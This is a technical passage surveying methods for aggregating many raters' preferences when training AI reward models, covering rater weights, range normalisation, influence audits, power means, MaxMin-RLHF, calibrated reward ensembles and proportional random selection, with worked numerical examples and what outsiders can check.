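The sizes of raters' weights are also meaningless unless the raters' scales are comparable. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten doesn't change that person's preferences, but it affects the collective ranking exactly as multiplying their weight by ten would. A rater weight of 0.3 is therefore meaningful only if we also know the length of the rater's vector or the range of their scores.

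A common solution is to normalise each rater's range, so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. This limits how much any one rater can change the result, but it makes influence depend on which options are in the set. Across the three ibuprofen answers in the running example, the majority's scores range over 1.3 points and the minority's over 1.29, so normalising barely changes the balance. If we add a curt and careless answer, with values of −2 for both detail and caution, the majority's range grows to 2.9 points and the minority's only to 1.46. After normalisation, the majority's preferences among the original three answers count for less than half as much as before, and the minority's relative influence nearly doubles, even though both groups rank the new answer last.

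Developers can reduce this effect by measuring the range over a large, representative sample of options, or by using the typical spread of a rater's scores instead of the extremes. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a related measure in one of their methods, which caps each person's loss at a fraction of the most that person could gain if the system served them alone. No such method measures how strongly people feel. Range normalisation treats the difference between best and worst as equally important to everyone, which is a reasonable default unless some people have much more at stake than others.

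### Weights that emerge from mutual adjustment

In some systems, nobody sets the rater weights. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) studies AI models that each learn from their own preference data while observing each other. Institutions that can't share their raw data might train models this way. In every round, each model shifts towards the answers that score highest on its own data, but is penalised for moving away from a reference. If each model's reference is an average of the models it observes, the models influence one another, and a collective rule emerges.

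Suppose each model's scores for the answers stay fixed throughout. The models then all converge on the answer *y* with the highest value of

(π₁/β₁) r₁(y) + (π₂/β₂) r₂(y) + … + (π_n/β_n) r_n(y),

where r is a model's score for the answer. The number β, called the temperature, sets how heavily a model pays for leaving its reference. The number π is the model's share of attention in the long run. To picture it, imagine a walker who keeps moving from a model to one that it observes, with probabilities equal to the attention it pays to each. The fraction of time that the walker spends at a model is its π. A model therefore has a large implied weight if widely observed models observe it, or if it pursues its own scores aggressively.

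The number of participants may hardly matter. In Vojnović's example of a central model and many outer models, each outer model places a share *a* of its attention on the centre, and the centre places a total share *b* on the outer models. The centre's long-run share of attention is a/(a + b). If *a* is twice *b*, that share is two-thirds, whether there are ten outer models or ten thousand.

A smaller example shows why the scale of the scores matters. Three models have the same temperature. The central model has an attention share of 1/4, and the other two have 3/8 each. The central model scores answer A 6 points above answer B, and the other two score B 1 point above A. With fixed scores, A's weighted lead from the central model is 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 and B's from the other two is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so all three models converge on A.

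The result changes if each model instead judges an answer by how often it would beat the answers currently favoured by the models it observes. A sure win is only 0.5 above an even chance, so the central model can contribute at most 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 to A. The others give B a 73% chance of beating A, which contributes 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17, so B wins. Counting only wins limits how much any model can contribute, whereas a model that doubles its scores in effect doubles its weight when scores count directly. This could easily happen by accident, because each institution normalises its own scores.

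Collective weights don't always emerge. If each model keeps its own fixed reference, the models generally settle on different answers. If the central model never updates while the others keep observing it, it influences them without being influenced in return. In the same example, the two outer models then give A a probability of 71% and B 26%, although both prefer B.

Vojnović tested the formula on three copies of a small language model, each trained towards a different quality in the HelpSteer2 ratings. The central copy got a dominant weight from a low temperature in one setup and from more attention in the other. After 25 rounds, the copies collectively favoured the formula's predicted answer on 94% of prompts in the first setup and 93% in the second. These figures cover only prompts where equal weights would have led to a different answer, so they test the weighting itself. But the models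 chose between two fixed answers per prompt, and the formula was better at predicting which answer would win than how quickly it would win.

People in a meeting don't follow these equations, but the same attention shares appear in an older model of human opinion by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which people repeatedly average each other's views. The model suggests that if a panel discusses its feature weights before averaging them equally, the members whom others listen to may already have most of the influence.

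### Auditing influence

Because influence has so many sources, the most reliable way to find it is to change the input and see what happens. Voting indices have to assume how people vote, whereas developers of a weighted rule have the raters' data and can usually sample the options. An audit could work as follows:

1. Collect a large sample of pairs of options that the system is likely to meet, and record which option the full rule prefers in each.
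2. Remove one rater's data, rescale the remaining rater weights so that they add up to 1, and repeat every later step, including any normalisation.
3. Count the pairs on which the decision has changed.
4. Restore the data and do the same for every other rater, and for each group of like-minded raters.
5. Repeat the test with altered data, for example with a rater's answers reversed or half of their labels missing.

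Testing the removal of whole groups is essential. In the 70/30 example, removing the 70 majority raters one at a time reverses a total of 16% of pairs, but removing them all together reverses 53%. Single removals miss most of the camp's influence because the remaining members take the place of whoever leaves. Another solution is to add raters in many random orders and average the change each one makes on arrival, as the Shapley–Shubik index does for votes.

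Wojtowicz and colleagues calculate a participation externality, which is the change in one person's welfare when the developers include another person's data. This shows who gains from changed decisions, which counting them doesn't. They applied it to a method that maximises total welfare while guaranteeing that nobody loses more than a set amount. The guarantee works like extra rater weight for anyone who would otherwise lose more than that. A few such people accounted for almost all of the externalities, and everyone else would have been better off without their data. The guarantee may still be justified, but equal starting weights would have hidden the loss to everyone else.

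An audit can also measure noise. To check for this, Wojtowicz and colleagues split each person's comparisons into two random halves, calculated all the externalities from each half, and correlated the results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the halves agree perfectly.

| Dataset | Comparisons per person | Features | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 480 | 5 | 0.90 |
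| Food donation | 45 | 7 | 0.46 |
| Language model answers | 57 | 15 | 0.39 |
| Moral Machine | 69 | 20 | 0.08 |

The correlation is lower when there are fewer comparisons per feature. The kidney data has 96 per feature, while the Moral Machine data has about 3, and its estimates for individuals are almost entirely noise. Auditors should run the same check before they report that a person has too much influence. Results for groups are probably more reliable, because errors in individual weights partly cancel out.

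If a group's influence differs from what the developers intended, they can adjust its rater weight and run the audit again. In the 70/30 example with evenly spread options, the minority needs a rater weight of 37% to win 30% of disputes under the arithmetic mean. At that weight, the arithmetic mean points in the same direction as the angular mean.

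## Alternatives to a single fixed weighted sum

A collective weighted rule adds up features to get each rater's score, then adds up the raters' scores. Because both steps are sums, the raters' feature weights combine into one readable list. Developers can replace the second sum to protect raters whom the rule serves badly or to alternate between several views, but they usually lose the single list.

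### From the total to the worst-off rater

The smallest change keeps one score per option but combines the raters' values differently. Suppose two raters have weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The first rater values answer X at 9 and answer Y at 5, while the second values X at 1 and Y at 4. With the weighted sum, X scores 6.6 and Y scores 4.7. If each answer's score is instead the lower of its two values, Y ranks first, by 4 to 1.

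Power means connect these two rules. If an option is worth u₁, …, u_n to the raters, and all the values are positive, its power mean is

(α₁u₁^p + α₂u₂^p + … + α_nu_n^p)^(1/p).

The weighted power mean combines the raters' values using an exponent p. When p = 1, it is the weighted sum. As p approaches 0, it approaches the weighted geometric mean, which raises each value to the power of its rater's weight and multiplies the results. As p falls towards −∞, it approaches the lowest value. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) studies this whole range.

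| p | Rule | X (9 and 1) | Y (5 and 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighted sum | 6.60 | 4.70 |
| 0.5 | | 5.76 | 4.69 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 4.66 | 4.68 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 2.65 | 4.65 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 1 | 4 |

Lowering the power mean's exponent p changes how much a point for one rater counts relative to a point for another. Under the weighted sum, an extra point for the second rater always counts 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 times as much as one for the first. Under a power mean, this ratio is multiplied by (u₁/u₂)^(1 − p). With the geometric mean, an extra point for the second rater counts 3.9 times as much at X, where that rater's score is low, but only 0.54 times as much at Y. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same effect as a reduction in the influence of users with very high values. If the rule takes the minimum of the raters' scores, the rater weights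 have no effect, and a group of 1% can decide as much as a group of 70%.

The same paper also lists subtracting a penalty for the variance of the raters' values as a way to favour equality. This penalty can make a better answer score lower. With a penalty of 0.2 times the weighted variance, Y scores 4.66, while an answer worth 20 to the first rater and 4 to the second scores 4.45, although it is better than Y for the first rater and no worse for the second. Power means with finite p never have this problem, because raising any rater's value raises the result.

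### Zero points, units and averages

Power means require a meaningful zero, which pairwise choices don't provide. Adding 10 to every value changes no prediction in the Bradley–Terry model, because the model uses only differences. But X's values become 19 and 11 and Y's become 15 and 14, and the geometric mean then favours X by 16.1 to 14.7. The geometric mean does remove part of the problem of comparing different people's scales. Multiplying one rater's values by ten multiplies every option's geometric mean by the same factor, so the order stays the same.

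Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use a related family that needs no zero point:

(1/s) × log((e^(su₁) + … + e^(su_n)) / n).

This approaches the plain average as the parameter s approaches 0, and the minimum as s falls towards −∞. Adding the same constant to everyone's values now leaves the choice unchanged. If seven raters hold the first view above and three hold the second, the rule switches from X to Y when s is between −0.25 and −0.26. But the units matter again. If all the values were ten times as large, the switch would come at about −0.026.

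The minimum is also easy to manipulate. In an example from Park and colleagues, raters divide 100% between two answers, and the system takes the lowest figure for each answer and rescales them to add up to 100%. One rater's honest split is 60/40, and everyone else's is 20/80. Honest reports produce 33/67. If the first rater instead reports 87/13, the result is that rater's preferred 60/40, however many others there are. Park and colleagues propose charging raters a cost that makes honest reporting their best strategy, which is more practical with paid annotators than with the public.

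Harsanyi's theorem is the usual argument for keeping the sum, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) relies on it. Any other rule must break one of the theorem's premises. Suppose two raters have equal weight. Half of system A's answers are worth 9 to the first rater and 1 to the second, and the other half are worth 1 and 9. System B's answers are always worth 4 to both. If developers take the minimum for each answer, A scores 1 and loses to B, although both raters do better on average with A. If developers average each rater's values before taking the minimum, A wins by 5 to 4, but the collective then prefers a mixture of two kinds of answer to either kind alone, which breaks collective rationality. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* recommends taking the minimum for each answer when a single run matters most, and averaging first when a system runs many times and its benefits accumulate.

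Someone must also choose the exponent p, and changing it normally means retraining the language model. *Projection Optimization* (2025) reduces this work by replacing the difficult problem with a series of problems that each use an ordinary weighted sum, as Shapira, Xiong and Singh explain in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*. They also describe how *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* prepares a small portfolio of systems so that, for each p in a wide range, at least one system is close to the best possible. People can then compare how the systems behave instead of debating the value of p.

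### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known use of the minimum in language models. The method first sorts raters into groups without using demographic labels. It assigns each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices, trains each reward model on its members' choices, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then trains the language model in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest average score and adjusting the model to raise that score.

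Chakraborty and colleagues motivate MaxMin-RLHF with what they call an impossibility result. They prove that the gap between a pooled reward model and a group's own reward model has a lower bound, which rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share shrinks. The name overstates the result, because no single system, including one trained with MaxMin-RLHF, can fully satisfy groups that want different things. But their experiments show how poorly a pooled model can predict a small group's choices. With two equal groups of simulated raters, the pooled model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the figures were 72% and 42%.

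They then trained Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on three such pairs of groups and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with the original's. The table gives win rates averaged over the three pairs.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Pooled, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled, first group ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% |

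The large improvement over the bottom row is partly due to the data, because MaxMin-RLHF appears to have been trained on equal-sized groups. The second group gains about four points over pooled training on equal-sized groups, in a test with only 50 prompts. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) later repeated a smaller experiment, in which the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones, and found that MaxMin-RLHF approached parity only when the minority made up about 20% of raters. A group's size doesn't affect whether MaxMin-RLHF prioritizes it, but the method still has to learn the group's preferences, and a small group supplies few labels.

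*MPO* (2025) shows that maximising the lowest group's score is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the groups' scores, with the group weights chosen to make that sum as low as possible. In the 70/30 example with detail and caution, if the original model's answers are evenly spread and typical answers score zero, the two groups get equal weights by symmetry. The collective rule is then (0.25, 0.43), and each group wins half the disputed pairs. These results would be the same if the minority made up only 1% of the raters.

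If the groups' own weights are readable, developers can publish a readable list for the finished system, but they can't state in advance how much each group will count. How much a group counts also depends on the zero points, because subtracting a constant from one group's scores makes that group look worse off without changing its preferences.

### Preferences that no single score can match

Every method so far that scores individual answers ranks them in a single order, but pooled preferences may not have one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers whose features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two-thirds of choices favour the first answer over the second, two-thirds favour the second over the third, and two-thirds favour the third over the first.

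If a reward model uses only the first feature, it can't tell the first and third answers apart, so it predicts an even split where the true split is two to one. With both features it can distinguish all three answers, but no set of scores can reproduce the cycle of majorities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each two-to-one majority requires a score difference of log 2. The differences around the cycle would then have to add up to 3 log 2, but they always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

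Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's excess loss is the sum of an embedding loss and an agreement cost. Excess loss measures how much worse the model predicts choices than a model that knew the exact vote shares. The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same, and it falls as the features become richer. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no set of scores can reproduce, and it tends to rise, because richer features reveal more cycles. In the example, adding the second feature converts an embedding loss of 0.057 per pair into an equal agreement cost.

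In tests with jokes, types of sushi and chatbot answers, the two parts moved in these directions as the number of features grew, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. Dong and colleagues conclude that the richest representation may not be the best. But with unlimited data and freely chosen scores, extra features can't increase the smallest possible total, because the model doesn't have to use them. Any rise must come from limited data, imperfect fitting or restrictions on the scores, such as the one in the paper's main theorem. For a readable rule, it matters more that a short feature list can hide conflicts among raters, which a longer list would reveal but not resolve.

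Three weighted rules together can match majority preferences that a single weighted rule cannot. The feature weights (−1, −2), (−1, 2) and (2, 1) each put the three answers in a different order, and each two-to-one majority among the raters is matched by two of the three rules, though not always the same two.

### Several rules whose votes match the raters'

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a general method in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They train a small ensemble of reward models whose shares add up to 1. The ensemble is perfectly calibrated if, for every prompt and every pair of answers, the combined share of the models that prefer the first answer equals the fraction of raters who prefer it. It is ε-calibrated if the average squared gap between these two numbers is at most ε. An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of about 10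 percentage points.

The ensemble can be much smaller than the population. If developers draw k raters at random and give their reward functions equal shares, the expected squared gap on a pair is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the fraction of raters who prefer the first answer. This is at most 1/(4k), so 25 functions are enough for an ε of 0.01, however many raters there are. In the running example, two weighted rules with shares of 0.7 and 0.3 are perfectly calibrated.

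In practice nobody has the raters' true reward functions, so Halpern and colleagues work from vote shares alone. They prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even with one prompt and exact vote shares, so no efficient method is known or expected. Instead, they build an approximate ensemble one model at a time, training the first model to reproduce the vote shares and each later model to focus on the remaining errors. After adding each model, they refit every model's share of the ensemble.

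The tests used eight reward models built on the language model Llama-3-8B and four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. One of the four datasets used scores from other models in place of human votes. Ensembles of two to four models matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single yes-or-no rule could, and the gains levelled off at around six models. A single yes-or-no rule is a weak baseline, though, because it is always at least 25 points off when raters split 75 to 25. A single Bradley–Terry model can predict 75% in that case if developers use its probabilities. The models in an ensemble also ranked answers differently from one another, which suggests that they had learned distinct preferences.

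The vote shares do not show who holds which view. Suppose half the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's favourite. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, but then B is the favourite of half the raters. A calibrated ensemble may therefore contain a "view" that no rater has. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also argues for keeping different preferences separate while learning rewards, but leaves interpreting the resulting reward functions to future work.

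Developers who know which rater made each judgment can assign members of an ensemble to particular raters. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) does this for labelling tasks. The method helped when each annotator had supplied many labels, but helped much less on a dataset with 670 annotators and uneven coverage, or on one with only three annotators.

Halpern and colleagues also want to keep extreme views out of the ensemble. They count a reward function as an outlier if it disagrees with raters much more often than the best single function does, and they prove a bound on how much removing outliers can harm calibration. The bound is weak when raters are divided. Even on the dataset where their raters agree most, the best function would disagree with about 16% of choices. To guarantee that outliers hold at most a fifth of the shares, the cut-off must be at least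 six times that, a disagreement rate of 96%. A lower cut-off could exclude ordinary minorities. In the running example, with evenly spread options, the majority's rule disagrees with a random rater on 20% of pairs and the minority's on 47%, so a cut-off of twice the lowest rate would remove the 30% minority.

An ensemble still has to produce an answer. The system can show the user each member's answer, merge the answers into one, let the user choose a member, or pick a member at random in proportion to its share. Only random selection makes the decision for everyone while preserving the shares.

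### A proportional chance for each first choice

Picking a rater at random and using their favourite answer also represents each view in proportion to its support, but the system needs to know every rater's favourite. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues look for the closest substitute that uses only anonymous pairwise votes.

They group people by their favourite answer. As the A, B, C example shows, pairwise votes don't determine the sizes of these groups, but they do limit them. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers it to every rival, so that group can't be larger than A's share of the vote in its worst head-to-head contest. Call this upper limit u. The system then chooses each answer with probability

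u for that answer / sum of u over all answers.

In an earlier example, three raters rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. A's worst pairwise result is 60%, B's is 40% and C's is 0%. These limits add up to 100%, so the system chooses A 60% of the time, B 40% and C never. These probabilities match the share of raters who rank each option first, whereas a pooled Bradley–Terry fit would always choose B.

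The limits often add up to more than 1. In the evenly split example, all three are 50%, so each answer gets a probability of one-third, including the one that nobody puts first. An answer that half the raters put first therefore gets only two-thirds of its proportional share. The researchers prove that no method based on pairwise votes can guarantee more than 2/M of that share in every case, where M is the number of answers. For a given dataset, however, dividing 1 by the sum of the limits gives a fraction of its proportional share that every group is sure to receive, and anyone with the vote shares can calculate it.

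The method satisfies four axioms. Raising an answer in someone's ranking never lowers its probability (monotonicity). If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets at least as high a probability (Pareto efficiency). Each group's favourite gets at least a certain fraction of the group's share (population-proportional alignment). The fourth axiom is the paper's cap on gains from lying (population-bounded manipulability). For this method, the cap is (w + 1)/2 for a group with share w, or 65% for a 30% group.

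Proportionality depends only on first choices, which suits text poorly because many answers are nearly the same. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, and the developers add a near-copy of A that splits all raters evenly against the original. A and its copy now have limits of 50% each, and B has a limit of 40%. Together, the two versions of A get 71% of the probability, and B drops from 40% to 29%.

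No method can guarantee proportionality and also always choose an answer that beats every rival by majority vote. The method therefore includes a parameter β and multiplies each limit by e^(βu) before rescaling. Setting β = 0 leaves the method unchanged. With β = 5, A's probability in the five-rater example rises from 60% to 80%, and as β grows further, the system always chooses the answer whose worst result is best.

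The experiments confirm the trade-off but not full proportionality. The researchers ranked 20 films using the preferences of 1,297 people, then trained a three-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They compared the language model's results with those of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The win rate is against random choice for films and against the original model for the language model. The last column shows what the worst-served group received as a fraction of its proportional share.

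| Task | Method | Win rate | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Pooled RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Films | Proportional, β = 0 | 60% | 0.49 |
| Favourite colours (simulated raters) | DPO | 86% | 0.00 |
| Favourite colours (simulated raters) | Proportional, β = 0 | 62% | 0.09 |
| Answers at different levels of expertise | DPO | 77% | 0.13 |
| Answers at different levels of expertise | Proportional, β = 0 | 76% | 0.14 |
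| Answers in different styles | DPO | 85% | 0.38 |
| Answers in different styles | Proportional, β = 0 | 84% | 0.50 |

On the expertise task, the worst-served group did almost as badly with the new method as with DPO. The researchers attribute this to noise from the language model that classified the answers, and say that measuring proportionality in language models is still an open problem.

### What an outsider can check

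The alternatives lack different features that make a weighted rule readable. The table covers the case where each rater's or group's scores come from published feature weights. In the language model experiments above, neural networks produce the scores, so an outsider could check even less.

| Method | Can an outsider predict the decision? | Can they see who counted for how much? | What can they contest? |
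|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | Yes, from one list | The rater weights, though influence needs an audit | A feature weight or a rater weight |
| Power mean | Yes, from every rater's list and p | Yes, but it changes with each option | p, a rater weight or a rater's list |
| Worst-off group | Yes, once training has set the group weights | Only afterwards | The grouping and the zero points |
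| Calibrated ensemble, random member | Only the probabilities | The shares of rules, which may not match real people | Gaps between the ensemble's votes and the raters' |
| Proportional chance for first choices | Only the probabilities | Only upper limits on each group's size | The vote shares, the list of answers and β |

Power means are the most readable alternative when there are few parties. Two partners in a firm can publish two lists of weights and a value of p, and anyone can repeat the calculation. With a thousand raters the calculation is still possible, but nobody could tell from the lists how much extra caution would make up for a loss of detail, because that depends on which raters are already doing badly. However, p makes explicit a value judgment that the weighted sum leaves implicit, so a critic can argue that p should be 0 instead of 1 without disputing anyone's preferences.

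Individual results are harder to challenge when the method is random. If a view has a 30% chance of prevailing, losing once doesn't show that the method is unfair. Even over 100 independent requests, the view will usually win between 21 and 39 times, so a complaint needs a long record. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that systems which learn their own way of combining preferences can violate a fairness requirement without visible signs, and proposes auditing them against the axioms of social choice theory. Developers of an ensemble of weighted rules could make its results easier to check by recording which rule the system drew for each answer. The user could then compare the answer with that rule's weights, and an auditor could test whether the draws matched the published shares.
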